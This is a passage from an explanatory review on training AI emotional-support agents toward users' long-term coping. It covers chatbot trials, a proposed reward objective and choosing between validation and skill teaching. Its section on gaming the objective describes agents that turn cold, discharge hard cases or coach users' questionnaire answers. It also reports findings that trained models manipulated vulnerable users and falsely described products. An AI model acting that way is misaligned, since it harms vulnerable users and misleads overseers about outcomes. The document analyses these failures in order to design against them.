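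- Memory did little. People saw a model with a memory as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but it was no more engaging and had no effect on their health. So there is little evidence here against letting an agent remember what helped last time, as Wood's contingent tutoring requires.

Kirk and colleagues say their experiment imitates a general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support, rather than one trained for therapy. It didn't teach any coping skills, so the result is evidence against the idea that warmth alone improves people's lives, but it doesn't show what warmth adds to good teaching.

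### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano tested the companion app Replika. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with it or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about belonging, friendships and satisfaction with social life) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

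The Replika users did report a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game players, but the difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions were about whether someone wanted company, support or a person to talk to right then, so a higher score could also mean that the Replika users felt needier.

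Four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This is evidence against the fear that companion apps hook anyone who tries them. It also fits less easily with Kirk's finding that relationship-seeking AI increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. The results may differ because Kirk's participants reported what they expected to do, while the Replika users reported what they had done. Feeling a little sadder when a study ends may not be enough to bring most people back.

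Both studies paid their participants, who had not necessarily wanted a companion. People who choose one may respond differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year without randomly assigning them to use it, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

### The trial that nobody has run

Therabot's better results than Replika's are not good evidence that therapy bots work and companions don't. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms and therefore more room to improve. They were compared with people who got nothing for eight weeks, whereas Replika's users were compared with people who played Wordle and enjoyed it. The studies also measured different outcomes. The wider evidence is similarly uneven, as *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds more randomised trials of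 therapeutic chatbots and more interviews and observational studies of companions.

No published trial appears to have compared the two designs directly and then checked how well people coped without either. Two small trials from 2026 come closest, and both compared a therapy bot with a general-purpose chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults to compare ChatMind, ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. ChatMind uses solution-focused brief therapy, a structured, goal-oriented method for finding solutions and making changes. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced depression more than the questionnaires alone, but ChatMind had no significant advantage over ChatGPT on any outcome, and the two differed by only 0.19 points on depression.

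The other trial, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), measured something nearer to coping. Its 45 university students each used a bot that taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a general-purpose chatbot or a static web page. Dialectical behaviour therapy teaches people to regulate strong emotions, and one outcome was a questionnaire about difficulties in doing that. Changes in scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, but with about 15 students in each, only a very large difference would have shown up.

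Teaching may still add something despite these results. General-purpose chatbots may already suggest breathing exercises and ways of reappraising a thought, in which case the groups got similar help. But a designer can't assume that following a named therapy makes a bot safer or helps its users learn more. Nick Haber's team at Stanford found in 2025 that therapy-focused chatbots did worse than general-purpose models on basic safety. When told about a lost job and asked which New York bridges are taller than 25 metres, one therapy bot offered condolences and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

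A bot can also conduct therapy well without anyone knowing what the user has learned. In *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Limbic, a company that sells AI to health services, reports that clinicians rated transcripts of CBT sessions without knowing whether a person or an AI had conducted them. Of the sessions run by AI with Limbic's clinical reasoning system, 74.3% scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. These ratings measure how well the AI conducted the sessions. Limbic also found a recovery rate of 51.7% among the users with the most exposure to its system and 32.8% among those with less, but people who are getting better may be more willing to continue.

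A direct test would build two equally warm and available designs on the same language model and randomly assign people with similar troubles to one or the other. After a couple of months, the researchers would remove both and see how people handled their next bad week.

### Why a therapy bot needs some relationship

Research on the bond between users and therapy bots offers evidence against making the bots as impersonal as possible, which Kirk's results might seem to support. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with the Kai.ai chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell by about 2 points more in the chatbot group than in either other group, on a 21-point scale. Students who reported a stronger bond with the chatbot also used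 it more and improved more, and the association with improvement was fairly strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.58).

Three months after the treatment, anxiety was still 2.08 points lower than in the waiting-list group, according to ReachMD. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so the comparison with group therapy is less impressive than it looks. HCPLive identifies the lead author, Anat Shoshani, as Kai.ai's chief psychologist. According to the study's press release on EurekAlert!, the platform also has a human support team on call around the clock, so the students were not relying on software alone.

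The direction of cause is also uncertain, since students may think well of the chatbot because their anxiety is easing. The trial did not randomize the strength of the bond the way Kirk's team randomized warmth.

The studies also measured different kinds of bond. Kai.ai's users rated its warmth, empathy and professionalism, while Kirk's participants said how sad they were that the conversations had ended. These results are compatible, because someone can think highly of a counsellor and still be glad not to need another appointment. Psychotherapists usually speak of a working alliance, which includes trust and liking as well as agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks for reaching them. Together, the results suggest designing for agreement, respect and trust while monitoring users' distress when the conversations end.

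A therapeutic alliance doesn't seem to require a long companionship. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, surveyed 1,205 Wysa users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, they rated the alliance at 3.64 out of 5 and its personal bond component at 3.98. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, gives typical scores of 3.36 and 3.80 and calls them close to those for CBT with a human. Some of this research comes from the companies that make the apps. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), who wrote *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, all worked for Woebot's maker. A score after five days may also reflect a good first impression more than the kind of alliance a patient builds with a therapist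 over months. Still, the scores suggest that an agent can be likeable enough to teach without a backstory or feelings of its own.

### Building a hybrid

Many designers already want to combine skill teaching with companionship. Therabot's makers argue for combining proven techniques with the less specific things that make therapy work, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The well-being app Flourish, which improved students' positive feelings in the trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), also mixes the two approaches.

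PAIR, a research prototype, is closer to a companion app. It uses what it remembers about a person to choose a strategy for regulating emotion, then guides them through it by voice or text. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan and Yong, 2026) reports a 14-day study in which 19 people used it. Participants felt understood, and they acted on guidance that suited their circumstances. When they corrected PAIR, it kept the correction for later sessions. A two-week study of 19 people can't show that anyone learned to manage without PAIR, but its memory is worth copying. Someone who says that counting breaths makes them more anxious shouldn't have to repeat it the next week. Quan and Yong also want users to control what such a system remembers.

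A hybrid can replace human help as well as supplement it. Eri Petherbridge, a psychology student interviewed by Hindustan Times, was seeing a therapist three times a week when she began using Ash and another bot between sessions, and she has since cut back on therapy. She says the bots don't tell her how to fix things and she still has to work it out herself, which is the aim of a skill-teaching design. But seeing a therapist less often is progress only if she can also manage when the bots are unavailable.

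A designer can choose from the table row by row. Owen's app should follow the therapy bot in the purpose of a session, the memory and the way a conversation ends, but be warm enough that he will open it when he is frightened. Its persona should be plainly software. Daily prompts make sense while he is learning and should then stop, as Therabot's did. Maureen, who wants an hour's conversation in the evening, is better off with a companion that offers a coping exercise if she asks and doesn't reward her for coming back.

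The two measures of success in the table are harder to combine. A company can give a bot a breathing exercise, a cartoon face and a polite way of ending sessions, but if it judges each new version by how long people talk, the features that shorten conversations will probably be the first it removes.

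## Writing the graduation objective as something a system can be trained on

A company that wants to keep those features has to judge new versions by a number that measures something other than how long people talk. Developers train a language model by scoring its replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This score is called the reward. The aim here is graduation, which means that someone uses the agent much less, or not at all, because they can now cope by themselves or with other people. Unlike the usual rewards, a reward for graduation therefore has to depend on what people can do when they aren't talking to the agent.

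### Rating a reply or a session

The most familiar reward is based on people's judgements of single replies. Raters choose the better of two replies, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, then train the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

Researchers who build emotional support agents often score the user's feelings instead. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), a language model reads ten conversations in which people rated their distress from 1 to 5 before and after, then predicts the final rating for a new conversation. A lower prediction means the supporter did better. *MICA* (2026) rewards each reply that moves a simulated user's emotional state closer to a target. It also credits a reply for later effects within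 the dialogue, but not for effects after the dialogue ends.

Suppose Owen's panic falls from 5 to 2 in each of two sessions. In the first, the agent counts his breaths. In the second, he does the breathing exercise himself and the agent only reminds him to start. Both sessions receive the same reward, although the second gave him more practice at coping alone.

Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, prove that no amount of session data can show whether an agent makes its users more or less capable. They imagine two agents whose conversations look the same in every recorded respect, including how much better people feel at the end. Between sessions, one agent's users become slightly more capable and the other's slightly less. The proof doesn't show that any real agent harms its users, but it does mean that finding out requires measuring the users later.

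Experiments on other kinds of help suggest that the worry is realistic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results in the short term, but they then did worse without it and gave up more easily. The harm may also take a long time to appear. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner whose skill grows with practice and decays when the AI does the work. Help can improve this learner's results at first and still leave them worse off than if they had never had it, and the apparent gains last longer when the AI is more capable.

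### When people like what weakens them

Ratings can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* sampled more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or down. It looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message in a romance. All three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

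Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on the chatbot's words, for instance by sending a message it wrote, and often regretted it. But approval was still above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false.

The same researchers checked whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into taking over, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best one from larger and larger batches of those replies. The share of disempowering replies barely changed. So this kind of training may not make the problem much worse, but a designer can't rely on it to remove it.

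This evidence is limited because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The study also doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. It is therefore evidence about people's agency, which overlaps with coping but isn't the same thing.

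One remedy is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on simulated customers' immediate ratings. Satisfaction rose steadily while the value customers got from their purchases fell below zero, partly because the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. When the simulated customers saw how the purchase turned out before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and value rose. Owen could rate January's sessions in June. But he may never know whether a different agent would have taught him more, which is harder to check than a television's resolution.

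Waiting longer doesn't help if the measure is still wrong. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see, moved from counting clicks to optimising for "long-term value". Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers mostly measured this value by whether people kept coming back. By that measure, Owen's progress in June would count as a loss.

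### A user with a mood and four capacities

Wang and colleagues propose an objective that covers months of use. They describe a user at session number k by a state:

sₖ = (eₖ, cₖ)

Here eₖ is passing emotion, such as Owen's panic at ten to nine, and cₖ stands for four capacities that last longer:

- Regulation is the ability to choose a way of managing a feeling that suits the situation, and to change it if it doesn't work.
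- Active coping means doing something about the source of stress or its consequences.
- Autonomy is making decisions that one endorses as one's own.
- Social connectedness is the sense of belonging and being close to other people.

The state then changes from one session to the next:

sₖ₊₁ = Φ(sₖ, dₖ, εₖ)

The conversation is dₖ, and εₖ is whatever stress life adds, such as the finance director's criticism in May. Φ is the unknown rule that turns all this into the next state. A session score combines e and c, but the equation separates them, so it can represent an agent that improves e in every conversation while c declines. Wang and colleagues call this the comfort trap.

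They score a policy, written π, which is the agent's rule for choosing replies. The score has four parts, each with its own time horizon:

- J₁ scores single replies on five qualities, including understanding the user's feelings, avoiding flattery and respecting the user's autonomy.
- J₂ is the change over one conversation in signs that the user is taking charge and starting to cope. The usual measure of relief is a special case that counts only the change in distress.
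- J₃ covers the whole period of use. It is the user's average capability across sessions plus a bonus for resilience.
- J₄ covers endings. It falls when users suffer from separation or keep trying to restore a lost companion, and rises when they successfully move to other support.

The resilience bonus compares a user's capability under stress with the level expected of people with the same capacities under the same stress. If people like Owen usually drop to 4 on a ten-point capability scale after a humiliating week, and he drops only to 5, the bonus is 1, multiplied by a weight β. This avoids penalizing the agent when a user has a bad month. But the expected score has to come from people who don't use the agent. If it comes from the agent's own users, the average bonus will be close to zero however good or bad the agent is.

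The formula doesn't capture graduation. J₃ averages over sessions, so people stop contributing to it once they stop having sessions. J₄ covers endings caused by shutdowns, restrictions and changes to the model or its persona, but not users leaving because they can cope. The fix is to score all users at fixed times after they start, say at ten weeks and six months, whether or not they still use the agent. This is in the spirit of Wang and colleagues' proposal, since they want researchers to measure people during periods of non-use.

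### The constrained programme and its Lagrangian

The four parts make up a single score, and three limits apply to it:

maximise J(π) = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + w₄J₄

subject to Dep ≤ δ, Aut ≥ α₀ and Soc ≥ σ₀

Each w is a weight of zero or more that sets how much its horizon counts. The table explains the limits, with invented values for Owen.

| Symbol | Meaning | For Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Dep | Of all the times the user deals with distress, the share that go to the agent and not to the user alone or to other people | He uses the app for 6 of 8 bad moments in a month, so Dep is 0.75 |
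| δ | The highest Dep allowed | 0.5 |
| Aut | The share of personal decisions in which the user freely took the agent's guidance, directed it by their own goals and evaluated it | If he sends his manager a message from the agent without reading it, that decision counts as 0 |
| α₀ | The lowest Aut allowed | 0.8 |
| Soc | The change in social connectedness since the user started | He feels closer to his colleague, so Soc is +0.5 |
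| σ₀ | The lowest Soc allowed | 0, meaning no decline |

By this definition of autonomy, people can rely on an agent and still be in charge. Owen loses the point for not reading the message, but he wouldn't lose it for asking for help. Wang and colleagues also warn against interpreting Dep on its own, since heavy reliance means something different when a person's capacities are growing.

Hard limits are awkward in training, so Wang and colleagues use a standard device, the Lagrangian, which turns each limit into a price:

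L(π; λ) = J(π) − λ₁(Dep − δ) + λ₂(Aut − α₀) + λ₃(Soc − σ₀)

Each λ is a weight of zero or more that sets the penalty for breaking the limit next to it. With λ₁ at 4, Owen's Dep of 0.75 against a limit of 0.5 lowers the agent's score by 4 × 0.25, or 1 point. The signs differ because Dep has to stay below its limit and the other two above theirs. The usual training method alternates between improving the policy at the current weights and adjusting the weights. A weight rises while the agent breaks its limit and falls towards zero while the agent keeps it.

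Nobody has yet trained or tested an agent on this objective. Wang and colleagues present it as theory and say the Lagrangian becomes usable only once someone can measure the capacities. They predict that an agent trained to build resilience would give equal or slightly less immediate relief. Little research could test this prediction. In their sample of 91 papers, 57 of the 60 that built or evaluated a system aimed mainly at relief, and none of the 91 measured users' capability or followed users over the long term. An AI coded these papers from their titles and abstracts, so it may have missed measurements that appear only in the full text.

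### Three policies over ten weeks

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose a company tries three versions of Owen's app on similar groups of users for ten weeks. Policy A comforts people whenever they ask, about five sessions a week. Policy B also starts at five sessions a week, but it teaches coping skills, gradually leaves more of the work to users, and is down to one session a week by the end. Policy C is curt and unhelpful, so most people quit within two weeks.

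| | A: comforts | B: teaches and fades | C: puts users off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly relief, out of 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Sessions per user in ten weeks | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Change in capability | 0 | +3 | 0 |

A company that maximises either engagement or relief picks A. One that wants people to use the app as little as possible picks C. To get B, the company has to maximise the change in capability and require average relief of at least 5. C fails that requirement, and B improves capability by 3 points while A leaves it unchanged.

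The choice still depends on where the company sets the floor. If it required relief of at least 7, only A would qualify. The company has to judge how much comfort people should give up now to cope better later, and it can't settle that mathematically. Denton and colleagues ask designers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values. The company could set a floor of 5 for Owen, who came to solve a problem. Maureen never asked to become more capable, so her companion should maximise her enjoyment within the limits on autonomy and social connection.

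The example also shows why the multiplier λ in a Lagrangian has to change during training. The objective becomes capability + λ × (relief − 5). If a designer fixes λ at 2, A scores 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 and B scores 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so A wins because the objective keeps rewarding relief above the required floor. If training lowers λ whenever relief is above the floor, λ falls towards zero and B wins.

### Four ways to write the aim

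The simplest option is to reward capability at the end of the period. This picks B in the example because the three groups were alike, but in a real market the groups would differ. An app that attracts confident people would score well without teaching them anything, and an app for people with severe anxiety would score badly even if it helped them a great deal.

Rewarding growth in capability corrects for where people start. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use a common version of this in training a mathematics tutor. When a student improves, the gain is:

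(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a student who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and one who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 have each closed half the distance to a perfect score. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) also counts the user's growth in skill alongside performance. It compares how well someone is likely to handle a situation with and without help, and steers them towards situations at the edge of their ability. For Owen in February, that might be a meeting he can manage with a reminder but not yet alone.

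Growth has two weaknesses as a reward. People tend to open an app when they feel worst and would often feel better in a few weeks anyway, so an agent that takes its first measurement then will get credit for improvement it didn't cause. A comparison group corrects for this. Rewarding growth also undervalues holding steady. Someone caring for a husband with dementia may be doing very well if they cope as well in December as they did in January, and Wang and colleagues deliberately include preserving a capacity in their aim.

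Penalising use is easy because every company already counts sessions, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether people learned anything. If the company scores each policy in the example as weekly relief minus a penalty for each session, the size of the penalty determines which policy wins. A wins at 0.05 points a session, and C wins at 0.2. B wins only if the penalty happens to fall between 0.1 and 0.125.

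Experiments that penalize people for using help are slightly more encouraging. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help less often when the penalty for asking was higher. Scores then rose by 1.95 points in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-penalty group and 1.32 in the low-penalty group, though the evidence for even the largest of these differences was weak. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) bases the penalty on the kind of help instead of the amount. A correct answer earns 10 points if the person worked alone or with guidance, 5 if they asked for a partial result and 1 if they asked for the whole answer. An objective for Owen's agent could similarly penalize the agent more for writing his opening sentence than for reminding him to breathe. Owen himself shouldn't be penalized, since a frightened person shouldn't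 have to decide whether help is worth a penalty.

A cap on reliance, like the limit on Dep, can protect people from the most extreme dependence, but it has no effect below the limit and gives the agent no reason to teach. If the company in the example caps use at 30 sessions and maximises relief, it chooses policy B. But a fourth policy that limits comfort to 30 sessions, gives relief of 7 and teaches nothing would score even higher.

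The best combination is to reward growth, require a minimum of relief and treat a high Dep as a reason to look more closely. The company should check the minimum for each user as well as on average, because an average of 6 can include users who score 1. For users who only want to keep the skills they have, the target should be no decline.

### What happens in training

Macina and colleagues came closest to testing such a reward, though in mathematics. They trained their tutor on conversations with a language model that played the student and made genuine mistakes. After each conversation, the student attempted a new problem of the same type and could see only its own side of the conversation, so the tutor couldn't earn a reward just because the right answer appeared in the text.

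The tutor still gave away answers. A small version of the model did so in 61% of conversations, and the student's measured gain was almost the same as when it did so half as often. Giving away answers no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the behaviour. Macina and colleagues had to add a rule penalising any conversation in which the tutor gave the solution, which cut the figure to 31%. An emotional support agent can't copy that rule exactly, because in January Owen needed someone to count for him.

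More important for graduation, the trained tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Such requests fell to 0.0% of its moves because each conversation dealt with one problem, and the benefit of independent work comes over several. The tutor also rarely offered encouragement, which its reward didn't cover. Developers who train an agent on one session at a time may therefore remove fading even though they are rewarding learning. Without a required minimum level of relief, they also have no reason to expect warmth.

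A student played by a language model can also take a test seconds after the lesson, but Owen's capability changes over ten weeks. In that time he exchanges hundreds of messages with the agent, talks to his colleague, sleeps badly and gets a new manager. Denton and colleagues note that it is hard to trace a long-term outcome to particular things a model did. A single number at week ten is very weak evidence of which messages helped.

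An older project made the problem manageable by limiting the system to three actions. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for a CBT programme for veterans with chronic back pain. Each week the software recommended an hour on the phone with a therapist, fifteen minutes with one, or an automated call. Its reward was the number of steps the patient walked, and it moved patients to shorter or automated calls as they improved. Experts could override it with rules, such as giving two full sessions to a patient whose activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. In the completed trial of 278 patients, the programme did at least as well as giving everyone ten hour-long sessions, and it used less than half the therapist time.

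That software decided how much help people got and left the content to therapists, so it doesn't show that developers can train an agent's every reply on a long-term outcome. But it suggests that they could start by writing a few complete versions of the agent, assigning users to them at random, and using the graduation objective to choose between them. They can wait to train individual replies on that objective until someone has shown which replies lead to growth.

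### How an agent could game the objective

An agent games an objective when it raises its score without achieving the aim. It can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. At least four kinds of gaming are likely with the graduation objective.

The easiest way for an agent to reduce use is to be cold. Policy C is openly cold, but an agent could also be friendly on good days and dull when someone is upset and wants to talk for an hour. Relief would fall first, and people would stop using the agent in bad weeks instead of good ones. Some would move to another chatbot. Dep doesn't measure this, because it covers only distress that people take to the agent, handle alone or take to other people. To find out, the company would have to ask those who left what they do now when they feel bad.

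An agent can also raise its average by discharging hard cases. If it tells people who aren't improving that they have finished, or refers them elsewhere, the average will cover only those who remain. The company can detect this by counting everyone who started and by checking whether people who were more unwell when they joined left sooner. Some referrals are right, so it should also check whether they led to an appointment. Overall averages won't be enough, because they can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

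Coaching users to answer questionnaires well is harder to spot. An agent that keeps telling Owen he is now someone who copes may get him to say so on a questionnaire in week ten. It could also ask him just after a good meeting. His scores would then rise without his behaviour changing. He would still call in sick or need the app open in his pocket. His scores would probably drop if someone else asked him differently worded questions on an ordinary day. Piette and colleagues chose step counts partly because people's answers to questionnaires depend on their mood and on what they think others want to hear. However, their patients still reported the counts themselves, by pressing keys on a phone.

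Finally, an agent rewarded for quick growth might teach only easy skills. Most people can learn a breathing exercise in a week, so the agent might teach breathing to everyone, including someone whose real problem is debt. The records would show the same two or three exercises for very different troubles, and the gains would disappear when people faced a new situation. Owen would do a breathing exercise before every meeting but never ask his manager for the agenda. To prevent this, the company can ask users at the start what they want to be able to do, and score the agent on whether they learn to do it.

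Any measure a company uses in training will become less trustworthy as the agent learns to raise it. The company should therefore keep at least one measure out of training, such as phone interviews with a random sample of former users, and stop training if that measure and the training measure begin to diverge.

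## Choosing between validation and skill teaching in a conversation

A score taken at week ten does little to help an agent choose its next reply. Suppose Owen writes, a few hours after a bad meeting, that he froze and that everyone now thinks he is a fraud. The agent can validate, which means telling him that his feelings make sense in his situation, or it can start teaching him something he could do next Monday. Agreeing that his colleagues think he is a fraud looks like validation but is a mistake, because the agent cannot know what they think, and his fear makes sense whether or not he is right about them.

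### What the theories recommend

Much of the research on emotional support agents bases the order of a conversation on Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. In Hill's model, the helper explores the problem with the person, then helps them understand themselves better (insight), and then helps them decide what to do (action). *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) adapted this model to create ESConv, a collection of support conversations that researchers now widely use to train and test agents. The supporters were crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Liu and colleagues thought reinterpreting someone's feelings was too difficult and risky for people with so little experience, so they replaced insight with comforting. They also left out challenging, Hill's term for pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs.

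That was a sensible precaution with crowdworkers, but it removed the stage at which Owen might reconsider whether his colleagues think he's a fraud. The three stages became exploration, comforting and action, and supporters could change the order as needed. Liu and colleagues warned that advice can be irrelevant or even offensive if the supporter hasn't explored the problem, and that comfort may not help much if it never leads to action.

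Marsha Linehan reached a similar conclusion with much more seriously ill patients, the chronically suicidal people for whom she developed dialectical behaviour therapy in the late 1980s. According to *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a focus on solving problems made these patients feel invalidated, and some became angry or left treatment. A focus on acceptance left their problems unchanged. Linehan therefore asked therapists both to accept patients as they are and to teach them new skills. The usual explanation is that validation makes emotions less intense, which makes learning easier. But *The who and what of validation* notes that researchers have done little to test how or why validation works.

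Linehan's approach doesn't settle how much validation and how much skill teaching Owen needs on a particular evening. In Carolyn Cutrona and Daniel Russell's optimal matching theory, that depends on how much control the person has over the stress. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults* explains the theory's distinction between action-facilitating support, such as advice and practical help, and nurturant support, such as empathy and a sense of belonging. Action-facilitating support suits stress that someone can change, like Owen's unprepared answers, while nurturant support suits stress that they can't change, like a death.

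The evidence for this matching is mixed. When 60 married people told their spouses about a stressful event, information was the only one of five kinds of support that they evaluated differently depending on how controllable the event was. Controllability may therefore be a better guide to when to give advice than to when to give comfort.

Repeated comfort can also do harm. Some people ask for reassurance, doubt the answer and ask again. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that reassurance lowers their anxiety, which makes them more likely to seek it next time. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) combined 38 studies with 6,973 people and found a moderate correlation (0.32) between this habit and current depression, though this doesn't establish which causes the other. Wang and colleagues cite research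 suggesting that repeated reassurance can prolong depressive rumination, so they recommend adding other strategies when someone keeps returning to the same worry.

Constant requests for reassurance wear out friends and relatives, but a chatbot will keep answering them. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) found more than 25 online posts in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder described using AI compulsively, for example to seek reassurance or to confess. Many asked how to stop. These posts show that the problem occurs, but there are too few of them to estimate how common it is.

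Validation may be safer to repeat than reassurance. If an agent tells Owen "You'll be fine on Monday," he can doubt that prediction by bedtime, but "It makes sense that you're dreading Monday" makes no prediction for him to doubt. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding.

### What developers build, and what their data contain

Developers have mostly built emotional support agents to comfort people. Wang and colleagues found that 57 of 60 system-building papers aimed mainly at relief. Fifty-nine of the papers named validation or comfort as a method, three named problem-solving, two named self-efficacy and none named reappraisal. All these counts come from an AI's reading of titles and abstracts, so they may understate the rarer methods.

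The conversations in ESConv are less one-sided. Liu and colleagues required supporters to pass training, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Help seekers rated their distress from 1 to 5 before and after each conversation, which counted as effective if the rating fell. Wang and colleagues used an AI to classify 300 of the collection's 18,376 supporter turns by their main function.

| Main function of the turn | Share of 300 turns |
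|---|---|
| Suggestions for solving the problem | 22.0% |
| Exploring the situation | 20.0% |
| Validation and comfort | 15.3% |
| Encouraging contact with other people | 10.0% |
| Building self-efficacy | 6.7% |
| Reappraisal | 4.0% |
| Boundaries and safety | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 21.7% |

Suggestions outnumber comforting turns in the conversations. Help that might change how Owen sees the meeting or his ability to handle it is rarer. An agent that imitated these conversations would often give him ideas but seldom help him examine the thought that he is a fraud.

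Wang and colleagues call the suggestions generic. But their codebook doesn't separate stock problem-solving advice from advice that fits the person, so the 22.0% may include some good suggestions. The coding is also rough. When AI models coded the same 40 turns four times, their average agreement was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no human checked the labels. Reappraisal accounts for only 12 turns, so coding a few turns differently would noticeably change its share. People wrote these conversations, so the percentages don't describe what current chatbots do.

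When developers write about skills, they may mean the agent's skills rather than the user's. *ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 34 skills for agents, such as how to respond to grief or resistance. With the library, one model's successful conversations rose from 13 to 31 out of 100. Success meant a high enough emotion score for a simulated user, so the result isn't evidence that anyone learned to cope. Still, the paper's opening example shows how sensible advice fails when it addresses the wrong problem. An agent advises someone struggling with a decision to list the pros and cons, and misses the self-doubt and fear of failure behind the struggle.

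Current models can write replies that comfort and advise at once. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated supportive messages about verbal harassment and scored those from language models above those from humans on validation, taking the person's perspective and encouraging action. Choosing when to comfort and when to advise seems to be harder. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) tested models on simulated help-seekers and included premature problem-solving and false reassurance in its list of errors. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) describes the opposite fault, over-validation, in which a model validates too early, too often or without enough evidence that it is warranted.

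### Experiments with different kinds of reply

Some experiments suggest that comfort alone does little for distress. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* found that messages offering a reappraisal reduced distress, while emotional support had about the same effect as saying nothing. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to a survey followed by one conversation with a reappraisal chatbot, or to the survey alone. The conversation reduced distress about the breakup, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain a month later. But no group had a purely comforting conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from telling the story.

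Another approach is to let users choose. *Moodie* (Tsai, Cherng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed for people troubled by the fear of missing out, the anxious feeling that others are enjoying things without them. Users could switch between emotional support and practical suggestions by typing the name of the mode. In a preparatory survey of 15 people, eight preferred emotional support and five preferred suggestions. One respondent wanted comfort when overwhelmed and suggestions when calmer, which is roughly the order Linehan's theory would predict.

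Ten people then used Moodie and eleven used plain GPT-4o for at least 15 minutes a day over one week. Fear of missing out, self-blame and rumination fell by similar amounts in both groups. The study had no untreated group, so it isn't clear that either chatbot caused the improvement, and a study this small could easily have missed a difference between them. The interviews are more informative. Most Moodie users preferred the emotional mode. GPT-4o users found its replies formal, and one complained of getting some sympathy at the beginning and end but only lists in between. Users' preference for the emotional mode doesn't show that it is more effective, and the study didn't compare the two modes with each other.

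In Quan and colleagues' two-week test of PAIR, which covered 1,093 sessions, the agent followed the ESConv sequence and aimed to reach a suggestion within about ten turns. It chose among four kinds of strategy, mainly according to how intense the emotion was and how controllable the situation was. Users' moods improved by similar amounts whichever kind it chose. This could mean that the choice doesn't matter or that PAIR mostly chose well, and only randomly assigning strategies could distinguish the two explanations.

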